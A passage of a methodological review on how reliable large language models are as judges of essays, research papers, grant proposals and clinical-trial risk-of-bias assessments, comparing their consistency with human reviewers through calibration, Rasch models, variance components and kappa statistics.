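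Calibration means adjusting a judge's scores to match human scores on a sample of essays. In an analysis that was not part of the registered plan, Sunkavalli calculated each judge's average deviation from the human scores and subtracted it from the judge's scores. The typical error on other Portuguese essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Rescaling the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154. That is still large, because giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores.

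Calibration matters more for pass marks. With a pass mark of 600, it reduced the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on all essays. On two of the English sets, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on a third they were harsher on the weak ones. A correction made for one form of scoring does not carry over to another. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five sub-scores, their severity moved by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A user who changes the review form should therefore calibrate again.

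### Many-facet Rasch models

Variance components describe a group of judges. To find out how severe a particular judge is and adjust scores for it, researchers in education often use a many-facet Rasch model. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of short summaries, the model compares the chance of each score with the chance of the next one up:

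$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k+1)}{P(\text{score } k)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \delta_c - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of text $i$, $\rho_j$ the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_c$ the difficulty of getting a high score on criterion $c$, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of the step from $k$ to $k+1$. All four are on one scale, measured in logits. If one judge is a logit more severe than another, the more severe judge's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 37% of the other's. In Sunkavalli's audit, the harshest and most lenient judges were 2.72 logits apart, so the most lenient judge's odds of giving the higher sub-score were about 15 times the harshest judge's.

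*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) combined the Rasch model with variance components. Three people, a trained classifier and GPT-4 gave a 0 or a 1 to short answers that teachers had written about classroom videos. The standard deviation of the raters' severity was 0.5 logits on a question about pupils' ideas and 2.5 on a question about how well the teacher in the video had responded to pupils, which is harder to define. A rater one standard deviation more lenient than average would multiply the odds of a 1 by about 1.6 on the first question and about 12 on the second. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both questions and the classifier was the strictest.

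The model can also reveal linked sub-scores. If a judge's general impression of an essay affects every sub-score, they will rise and fall together more than the essay's quality can explain. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the average correlation between sub-scores after removing what the Rasch model predicts. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained raters on two of the English sets, which suggested a stronger halo effect in language models.

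The result reversed when the judges scored the same two English sets as the people. The judges' median correlation was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two trained raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because this comparison was added only after an earlier one had been unfavorable to the models. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

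Rasch models make strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the standard version for assuming that all raters are equally consistent, an assumption contradicted by a sixfold difference in rerun variance. *Rating the Raters* (2026) defends the strictness, arguing that poor fit is useful information about the raters or the thing being measured, not a reason to adjust the model. In Sunkavalli's audit, the fit was poor because the sub-scores were so closely linked, so Sunkavalli checked the severity estimates against plain averages, which ordered the judges the same way. When every judge scores every essay, averages are often enough. The Rasch model is more useful when judges have scored different documents, as human reviewers usually do.

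### Human and model raters of a Chinese exam

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) estimated the same components for people and models. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained exam raters and seven models then scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old, and the texts were short, as students had 15 minutes to write each one.

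With two raters and two texts of each kind per student, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The models differed less in average severity than the two people did, but disagreed more about particular texts. The interaction of student, task and rater, which includes random error, made up about 30% of the variance in the models' scores and 8 to 10% in the people's.

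The study also shows how much a coefficient can depend on what the researcher treats as fixed. The table gives the reliability of one rater's score for one text.

| | People, stories | People, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this task matters | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Any similar task could have been set | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

An ordinary correlation between two raters corresponds to the upper row, because both raters score the same task. The drop for emails is large because a student who did well on one email often did less well on the other. An exam board that wants to measure a student's Chinese rather than the ability to answer one particular email needs the lower row.

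Song and colleagues also projected that a panel of one person and two models would be more reliable than a panel of three models. For emails, they projected that adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model would make the average less reliable, because the person's weight would fall from a half to a third. Equal weighting is therefore not always the best way to use an extra rater. All these estimates are imprecise, because the study had only two human raters and 30 students.

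The share of variance that comes from severity depends on the task, so a user cannot apply variance components from one task to another. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in Sunkavalli's audit but under 4% for Song and colleagues' models. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, where raters judged exam questions rather than documents, it accounted for 16.4% among ten teachers and 2.6% among five models.

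### Crossed designs on longer documents

No published study includes a full set of variance components for model reviews of research papers, but several contain part of the data needed to estimate them. Qin and colleagues tested ten prompts on one model but only one prompt on three others, so their study cannot show whether a prompt has the same effect on every model.

Hatzel and colleagues came closer, because all six of their models used the same five prompts. They analysed each model's average error and did not estimate the components, but their results suggest a strong interaction between prompt and model. No prompt was best for every model, and no model had the same best prompt for accepted and rejected papers. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's average error was 0.58 points with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five. Anyone with the individual scores could estimate the components,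 but the share due to wording would be inflated because the prompts set different standards.

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of interaction in a crossed study of student essays. Three models marked 153 long psychology essays from three British universities under each of 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of detail in the criteria, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks and three ways of reaching a mark. Detail in the criteria explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between prompts for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no significant effect for the other two models. For GPT-5.4, the way of reaching a mark mattered most.

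For a single essay, the choice of prompt mattered little compared with the essay's quality, accounting for at most 2% of the variation in marks on Corsi and colleagues' measure. But small shifts in the same direction on every essay don't cancel out. At one university, the typical error was 5.8 marks out of 100 with the best combination of model and prompt and 10.9 with the worst, compared with 7.0 for giving every essay the average mark. Choosing the best and worst of so many combinations on the same essays exaggerates this gap.

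In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) crossed 16 models with several prompts and seven rating tasks on transcripts of school mathematics lessons. They analyzed the squared gap between each rating and how much the teacher's pupils later learned, so their results describe prediction error rather than variation in the ratings. Model accounted for about 7% of the variation in this gap and prompt for about 2%. Much more came from how a given model handled a given transcript on a given task (19%) or under a given prompt (14%). Switching models or prompts would therefore improve some predictions and worsen others, with little overall gain.

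### Planning a study

A small pilot can show where the error comes from before anyone pays for a large study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends crossing the conditions that vary in real use, including a broad set of plausible models. In one test, three models judged whether 141 short chatbot replies were safe. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing was estimating the average safety of all the replies, so differences between replies counted as error. In a study of reviewers, the scores should reflect differences between documents, so the best design may differ.

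For whole documents, a reasonable study might use 100 documents, six wordings, six models and two runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 reviews. At the average of 5.8 cents per review that Leysen and colleagues paid, this would cost about $420.

The documents should be a random sample of those the system will review. If the researcher stratifies the sample to include enough strong and weak papers, the analysis should weight each group by how common it is among the documents the system will review. A hundred documents are enough to estimate the variance between documents fairly well.

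Kishore recommends six to ten equivalent wordings. They take little effort to write, so there is little reason to stop at three. Two runs are enough to estimate rerun noise, because the estimate pools the differences between runs across all 3,600 combinations of document, wording and model. If money is short, the researcher can rerun only a random sample of the documents and spend the savings on more models.

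At least two people should review each of the same documents, so that the study can estimate the same components for human reviewers. Several of these people should review some of the documents again after a long interval, to measure how consistent human reviewers are with themselves, which most studies don't do.

The number of models is the weakest point of nearly every design. Each model provides only one observation for estimating the variance between models, however many documents it reviews. Suppose a study finds that model severity has a standard deviation of 50 points. If severities follow a normal distribution and the study measures each one almost exactly, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation depends on the number of models.

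| Models in the study | 95% interval for a standard deviation of 50 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26 to 314 |
| 4 | 28 to 186 |
| 6 | 31 to 123 |
| 10 | 34 to 91 |
| 30 | 40 to 67 |

Three or four models are too few to tell whether models differ slightly or enormously in severity. The same applies to wordings. Even with the twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit, where the estimated dependability of one score is 0.59, varying only the severity component within its interval gives values from 0.44 to 0.64. The true uncertainty is larger, because half of the judges were Claude models and no list of models is a random sample of those someone might use.

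A researcher with three or four models can treat them as fixed and make claims about only those models. Anyone who wants to generalize to other models should report an interval for each variance component along with the coefficient, and test the projection on a model outside the study.

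## Models and people compared on papers, abstracts and grants

A comparison between models and people is fair when the same factors vary for both. Two runs of one model correspond to one person reviewing the same documents twice, and two different models correspond to two different people.

Comparing the agreement between a model's reruns with the agreement between two different people can make the model look twice as consistent when it is no more consistent than they are. Suppose that, for models and people alike, real differences between papers, a reviewer's lasting preferences and passing noise each contribute a variance of 1. Two reviews by the same reviewer then correlate at 0.67, and reviews by two different reviewers at 0.33. The comparison would give 0.67 for the model and 0.33 for people, although one person reviewing the same papers twice would also reach 0.67.

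An average of three model scores should be compared with an average of three human scores. Models and people should also review the same documents with the same information, and the human scores should be the ones given before any discussion.

### APRES and the human committees

Zhao and colleagues used APRES, their system for scoring and revising papers, to test consistency. They ran it with o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. Each "committee" was one model's ranking of all the papers. They turned the models' judgements into decisions in four steps.

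1. A model reviewed each paper with a rubric of more than 60 items, which an automated search had selected because it predicted citations.
2. A judge model read two randomly chosen papers along with their reviews and picked the better one.
3. A program updated the papers' ratings with Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system, until the ratings settled or the judge had made 20,000 comparisons.
4. The top 25% of papers counted as accepted and the rest as rejected.

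The fixed 25% acceptance rate removes differences in severity, so the experiment measures only whether two rankings put the same papers in the top quarter. Zhao and colleagues counted how often two sets of decisions differed and compared the results with the NeurIPS experiments, in which human committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. At this acceptance rate, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5% of papers. To match the human kappa of about 0.34, two models could disagree on at most about 25%.

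| Comparison | Human counterpart | Is the NeurIPS rate a fair baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run twice | One committee that decides twice and has forgotten the first time | No, it favours the model |
| Two models from one company | Two committees of people with much the same training | Only partly |
| Two models from different companies | Two separate committees | Yes, roughly |

A single model run twice made very stable decisions, and two models from the same company also agreed well. Agreement varied across companies. Many pairs disagreed less than the human committees had, but some disagreed more than a random baseline. With two models from each company, there were only four such pairs.

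When a pair of models is at the random baseline, their top quarters overlap no more than two random selections of papers would. At least one of the two models probably ranked the papers poorly, because the overlap should have been larger if both models' ratings had followed the conferences' decisions, as Zhao and colleagues report for their rating system.

The choice of papers made the models' task harder. Conferences had accepted about half of them, because NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree, so the 25% cutoff fell among papers that were mostly good enough to get in. People also agree less on such fine distinctions. But the models had more judgements to average. The test set had about 2,670 papers, so 20,000 comparisons gave each paper about 15, while a NeurIPS committee had three or four reviews per paper. If a single human review has a reliability of 0.25, an average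 of 15 would have a reliability of 0.83.

The experiment supports the claims that a fixed model gives repeatable decisions under this procedure and that some pairs of models agree more than two NeurIPS committees did. It doesn't support the general claim that model committees are more consistent than human ones, because the result depended on the pair. Zhao and colleagues also call the models' ratings a more reliable signal of paper quality. That claim needs separate evidence, and they provide some. Scores from the rubric predicted a paper's citations with an average error of about two, compared with nearly five for human scores. But the rubric was selected to predict citations, which human reviewers were not trying to do.

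### How noise limits the match with human scores

Many studies measure how closely a model's scores match human scores instead of how well models agree with each other. A correlation divides the variation that two sets of scores share by the product of their standard deviations. Random noise adds nothing to the shared part but makes both standard deviations larger, so it always pulls the correlation down. If $R_h$ is the reliability of the human scores and $R_m$ that of the model's, then

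$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the two sets of true scores. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the highest correlation anyone can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a human reliability of 0.3 and a model reliability of 0.9, that is about 0.52, even if the model's true scores match the people's perfectly.

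| Reliability of the human scores | Model reliability 0.4 | Model reliability 0.9 | Perfectly repeatable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The same correlation can therefore be impressive or mediocre, depending on how reliable the human scores are. Suppose a model with a reliability of 0.9 correlates at 0.40 with human scores. If those scores come from single reviewers with a reliability of 0.3, the true scores correlate at about 0.77. If each human score is instead the average of three such reviewers' scores, reliability rises to 0.56 and the highest correlation that could be observed rises from 0.52 to 0.71, so the true scores correlate at only 0.56.

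The first column of the table is realistic for a small model. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of abstracts had a reliability of 0.417, even though the standard deviation of each paper's ratings averaged only 0.23 points.

The formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'. Shared mistakes can push the observed correlation above the ceiling.

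Noise in human scores is also a weak explanation for disagreement between models and people when a study compares averages over many papers, because most of the noise cancels out. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared human scores with those of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. The average human score was 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models read the text without the figures, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. A second set of human reviewers would probably have differed less between groups than the first, since the groups reflect the original reviewers' opinions, but they would have been very unlikely to give all the groups the same average score.

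### Conference abstracts

Liu and colleagues compared three models with 14 people on 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a children's hospital in Ohio. Each abstract had up to 360 words, plus a short summary. Two randomly assigned people rated each one from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, while ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated all 160 with the same rubric. The composite score is the average over the criteria.

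| Criterion | Average of the three models | One model | ChatGPT and people | Gemini and people | Claude and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Results | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Research question | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Impact | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| General applicability | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

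All the figures are intraclass correlations. The published figures for agreement among models describe the average of three models' scores, so the figures in the one-model column come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse. The figures for agreement between models and people also describe averages. If each covers two ratings, the human average and the model's score, then Claude's 0.55 for the composite corresponds to 0.38 for a single rating.

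On the composite score, the models thus agreed with each other more than with people. It would be fairer to compare agreement between two models with agreement between two people, but the study doesn't allow this because Liu and colleagues describe agreement among the people as moderate without giving a coefficient.

Without that coefficient, the low figures for impact are hard to interpret. People may disagree so much about impact that no model could match them, or the models may be bad at assessing it. Disagreement among people can't fully explain the low figures, because Claude and Gemini were compared with the same human scores and got 0.31 and 0.00. The models' scores for impact also agreed quite well with each other, so the models seem to assess it in a similar way that differs from how people do. Their scores agreed least on the research question, yet all three models came closer to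 the human scores there than on impact.

Here too, scores that were close on average differed widely for individual abstracts. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's composite scores averaged only 0.02 points below the human ones, but the gap for a single abstract typically ranged from 1.13 points below to 1.08 above.

Liu and colleagues see an advantage in having each model rate all 160 abstracts, because this held every abstract to the same standard. Each person rated between one and 28 abstracts, and some were more severe than others, so an abstract's score depended partly on who rated it. This advantage doesn't depend on the model being more consistent than a person, since one person with enough time to read all the abstracts would also provide it.

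### Grant proposals

People did better than models in a study of Swedish grant proposals. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications from 1994 for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Wennerås and Wold had used the same applications in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores. The reviewers' scores are available because the records are public in Sweden.

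Six medium-sized open-weight models scored each application from 0 to 4 on the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. Each model did this five times, and the researchers averaged the runs.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.34 on average |
| One model and the expert scores | 0.22 on average |
| The best model, Gemma 3 27B, and the expert scores | 0.33 |
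| Two expert panels | 0.62 |

The first and last rows are roughly comparable, and the panels agreed with each other much more than the models did. But the panel figure comes from only 26 applications that went to two panels, and its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.81, so the true gap could be small. Sandström and Thelwall add that individual reviewers probably agree less than panels do.

Noise in the panels' scores explains little of the poor match between models and experts. If one panel's scores have a reliability of 0.62, a perfect model would correlate with them at 0.79. With a reliability of 0.32, the bottom of the interval, a perfect model would still correlate at 0.57, well above the best model's 0.33.

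A better explanation is that the models and panels had different information. The fellowships depended heavily on the applicant. The models read proposals without the figures or the applicant's personal details, while the experts came from a small national community and may have known many of the candidates. The models also did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal, which led Sandström and Thelwall to call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses". A fairer test would give the models and experts the same redacted file.

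A funder may still find such weak scores useful for limited purposes. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to pick out the proposals that look weakest, then has two experts read those quickly. It rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. This protects good proposals that happen to get a low score from the model, but it doesn't catch weak ones that score too high, which go on to a full review.

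### Three models and 300 ICLR papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviewers on papers from ICLR 2026. The sample had 100 papers chosen for talks, 100 chosen for posters and 100 rejected, matched by topic. Each model reviewed every paper only once.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
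| Average of the human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. The published test statistics fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the numbers the paper lists. If those were the sample sizes, GPT-5.4 rated a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. In *Style over Substance?*, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 71% on 504 papers from the same conference.

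The figure for the average human rating was 92%, but this baseline unfairly favours the people. The conference used those same ratings to make its decisions, so they were bound to fit. They were also averages over several reviewers, while each model gave one rating on a six-point scale. A fair human baseline would be a single reviewer whose rating was not used in the decisions.

The failure to tell talks from posters seems less serious for the same reasons. Human ratings helped decide which papers became talks, and a different committee might have chosen differently, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had only three talks or special mentions in common. A clearer sign of a problem is that Gemini gave sixteen rejected papers an 8, which was also its typical rating for papers chosen for talks.

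Reviews by models and people also contained different criticisms. The models' reviews more often mentioned a lack of comparisons with earlier methods, while people's reviews more often mentioned how much computing power a method needed. Two reviewers who both give a 4 may therefore ask for different revisions.

Other studies compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *PRAIB* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-5 and human panels was 0.36 at ICLR and 0.26 at NeurIPS, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 for the people alone. The human figure for ICLR is close to the correlation of 0.33 that Arbuzov and colleagues calculated for reviews after discussion. If the people in this sample had also discussed the papers, GPT-5 did better than it appears from these figures, because it had no part in the discussion.

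*Just Ask the Model*, a study of research papers that the evaluation service The Unjournal had sent to experts, also found that a model's ratings were comparable to those of one more expert, although they clustered towards the middle of the scale. These results concern agreement with people, so they don't show whether, or by how much, a model is more consistent than a person when rating the same document again.

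### Correctness and importance

A finance study found a result similar to the low agreement on impact in the study of conference abstracts. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from the 2024 meetings of two finance organisations and averaged each paper's score over four runs. They chose this old model because its training data ended before the meetings. They then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

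A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. The scores for correctness and clarity of writing predicted publication, but the scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a referee guide that stressed importance did not help. GPT-5's scores for correctness differed in the same way from its scores for originality and significance.

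The noise in editors' decisions cannot explain why the model's correctness scores predicted those decisions and its significance scores didn't, because all four scores were compared with the same decisions. Noise in the model's own scores might explain it. Its overall scores had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points out of 100, and if its significance scores vary mostly at random, they can't predict the decisions well. An intraclass correlation for each criterion would help to distinguish an unreliable score from a consistent one that measures the wrong thing.

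The result could also be due to chance. Only 6.5% of the 276 papers in the main analysis, about 18, reached a top journal, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of significance. The same pattern in 41 accounting papers makes chance less likely, though that sample is even smaller.

Lu and colleagues conclude that journals can leave the technical check to a model, while people should judge how much a paper contributes. People often disagree about importance, but that doesn't show whether a model would judge it less well. If editors reject most papers for being unimportant rather than wrong, as the guide for referees suggests, a model that is reliable about correctness will help only a little in choosing what to publish.

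### Better reviews and consistent verdicts

The most favourable result for AI reviewers concerns the quality of their reviews. King and Worthington used 124 draft papers, mostly from the social sciences, that Harvard's rapidPeer service had sent to well-paid experts. Ten of the papers had two human reviews, so there were 134 human reviews in total. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

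GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the web-enabled AI reviews won 132 of the 134 pairs and that the other two had no consistent winner.

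Three former journal editors, who had not read the papers, also compared ten pairs of reviews each without knowing who had written them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. In a separate check against the manuscripts, 5.5% of the assessed claims in AI reviews produced without tools were wrong, compared with 15.9% in human reviews.

To test whether a model favors writing that resembles its own, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting and when the comparison was limited to reviews of similar length.

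*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays other objections: a model had produced the dimensions on which the judge compared reviews, the study reported no kappa or similar measure of agreement between people and models on those dimensions, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. These objections weaken the results for particular aspects of a review more than the result for the editors' overall preference, though 30 judgements are a small sample.

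In other comparisons of review quality, models and people are closer. *CMU Paper Reviewer* reports that scientists rated GPT-5.2's full review at least as highly as the best human review on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington cite two other studies. In one, of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

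These preferences don't measure how consistent verdicts are. The rapidPeer guidelines told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so most of the reviews had no verdict to compare. Each paper also got only one AI review per condition. Hatzel and colleagues point out more generally that studies of how people perceive reviews don't show whether models reach the same judgements as human reviewers.

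Two excellent reviews can differ because neither is complete. Suppose a paper has 30 real weaknesses and a good review describes ten. If two reviewers each choose ten at random, their reviews will share about three on average. Every point in both may be correct and useful to the author, but if one weakness is fatal and appears in only one review, the editor's decision would depend on which review they received.

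Review quality can affect consistency. A false criticism can lead to rejection in one review and be absent from the next, so making fewer false criticisms reduces one source of conflicting verdicts. If every review found every important flaw, any fixed rule for turning flaws into decisions would give the same result each time. A model that beats a human reviewer in a comparison may still be far from that point, because the better of two reviews can miss most of the important flaws.

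King and Worthington's material could be used to answer part of the question, because their two conditions already provide two AI reviews of each paper, produced with different prompts and tools. Editors could each read one of the two reviews and recommend a decision. The agreement between their recommendations would show how much the outcome depends on which AI review they read. Some editors would have to judge the same review, to separate the reviews' effect from the editors' own inconsistency. The human baseline would be the agreement between recommendations based on two people's reviews of the same paper. Only ten papers have two human reviews, so rapidPeer would first have to commission more second reviews.

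## Models and people compared on medical evidence and legal documents

Medical reviewers and litigation lawyers sort documents by written criteria, which should leave less room for taste than judging how much a paper contributes. Both people and models should therefore be more consistent, but this is only partly true for medical evidence, and there is too little public evidence on legal documents to tell.

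### How reviewers rate the risk of bias

The way researchers run a clinical trial can bias its result. For example, if doctors can guess which treatment the next patient will get, they may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Systematic reviewers therefore rate each trial's risk of bias, usually with a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

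The older tool, RoB 1, has seven domains, and the reviewer rates each as low, unclear or high risk. The newer one, RoB 2, dates from 2019 and has five: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. In each domain the reviewer answers signalling questions, such as whether the allocation was random, with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A decision tree converts the answers into a domain rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", and the overall rating is normally the worst of the five.

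Small inconsistencies add up across the five domains of RoB 2. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, had OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an early 2025 model, assess 29 trials twice with the tool. On average, the two assessments agreed on 89% of the domain ratings, but they agreed on all five domains for only 17 trials (59%). That is close to the 56% (0.89 to the fifth power) expected if ratings changed independently across domains.

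### Four models on 200 trials

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of self-agreement. Four models, all now old, assessed 200 trials from their full text. Half the trials came from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1, and half from meta-analyses that had used RoB 2 and appeared in leading medical journals. A second researcher then repeated every assessment from a new account. The table gives unweighted kappas, with the published human ratings as the standard.

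| Model | RoB 1, rerun | RoB 1, with people | RoB 2, rerun | RoB 2, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

None of these models was very consistent across reruns. On RoB 1, Grok 3 had the highest rerun kappa but nearly the lowest agreement with the human ratings. The intervals for agreement with people are wide, however, at 0.20 to 0.59 for DeepSeek and 0.10 to 0.46 for Grok.

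The low figures for RoB 2 look less poor next to human ones. Nyrhi and colleagues cite kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 for agreement between trained people using the tool. The models' kappas of 0.34 to 0.52 are not comparable with that range because they measure agreement between reruns.

The models differed from people on RoB 2 partly because of noise and partly because their ratings were shifted towards "some concerns" and "high risk". Overly strict judgement is a better explanation for this shift than missing information. The models failed to find the trials' protocols online, which a reviewer needs to judge whether the researchers reported their results selectively. Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human rating for that domain wherever the protocol was missing and recalculated the overall verdict. Kappa barely changed for ChatGPT o3, at 0.05, and rose to 0.19 for DeepSeek, which suggests that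 the models were too strict in the other domains.

Kappa also does not show which trials a model gets wrong. Gemini had the highest kappa on RoB 2, but it gave a high-risk rating to only 5% of the trials that people had rated as high risk.

### A second human team

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, collected new human ratings, which most such studies lack. They drew one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses. Three reviewers who had not seen the published ratings assessed each trial with RoB 2 and settled their differences by discussion. ChatGPT o3 assessed each trial once. The table compares the overall verdicts. The weighted kappas give half credit for a difference of one step, and the unweighted ones are calculated from the 50 published sets of ratings.

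| Pair | Same verdict | Weighted kappa | Unweighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the new panel, before discussion | 70% | 0.56 | not available |
| New panel and original authors | 54% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| New panel and ChatGPT o3 | 46% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Original authors and ChatGPT o3 | 36% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The last figure is almost the same as the 0.06 that Nyrhi and colleagues found for this model on other trials. The apparent twofold difference between the two studies comes mostly from the weights.

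Agreement was higher within a team than between teams, as in the grant panels. Kappa measured within one team is therefore too strict a standard for an outside reviewer, human or model. The between-team kappa of 0.36 is a fairer baseline. The model's kappa of 0.23 is lower, but with 50 trials the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The model also rated the most trials as high risk, at 34%, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. This may be partly because the model was instructed to judge only what the article reported, while the panel looked up trial registries, and a reviewer with less information will have more concerns.

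Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model may make assessments more efficient and consistent. Their design cannot support the claim about consistency, because the model rated each trial only once.

### The same 100 trials, assessed again

Results can change when another team repeats the work. In a 2025 letter, *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*, Descamps, Resche-Rigon and colleagues reassessed 100 trials that Kuitunen and colleagues had assessed with GPT-4o and RoB 2. The model's overall verdict matched the published human one for 55% of the trials in the original study and 30% in the repeat, so the model's verdicts differed between the two studies on at least 25 trials.

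The letter attributes the drop to intrinsic fluctuations in the model. Such fluctuations probably do not explain the whole drop, because random changes mostly cancel out over 100 trials. A net loss of 25 matches suggests a systematic change, such as in the model version or the way the articles reached the model. The letter describes the second model both as the same one and as an updated one.

Better evidence of noise came from five trials that had accidentally entered the original sample twice, through different meta-analyses. The published ratings were identical for both copies of each trial, but GPT-4o rated the copies differently. It rated one trial's risk of selective reporting "low" the first time and "some concerns" the second.

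Descamps and colleagues also tested a commercial framework that feeds the model structured full text. It matched people on 73% of the randomisation ratings, compared with 42% for their plain repeat. On the overall verdicts, it matched people only 40% of the time. The letter lists the framework's vendor, DeepDocs, among the authors' affiliations but declares no conflict of interest.

### Screening the same abstracts twice

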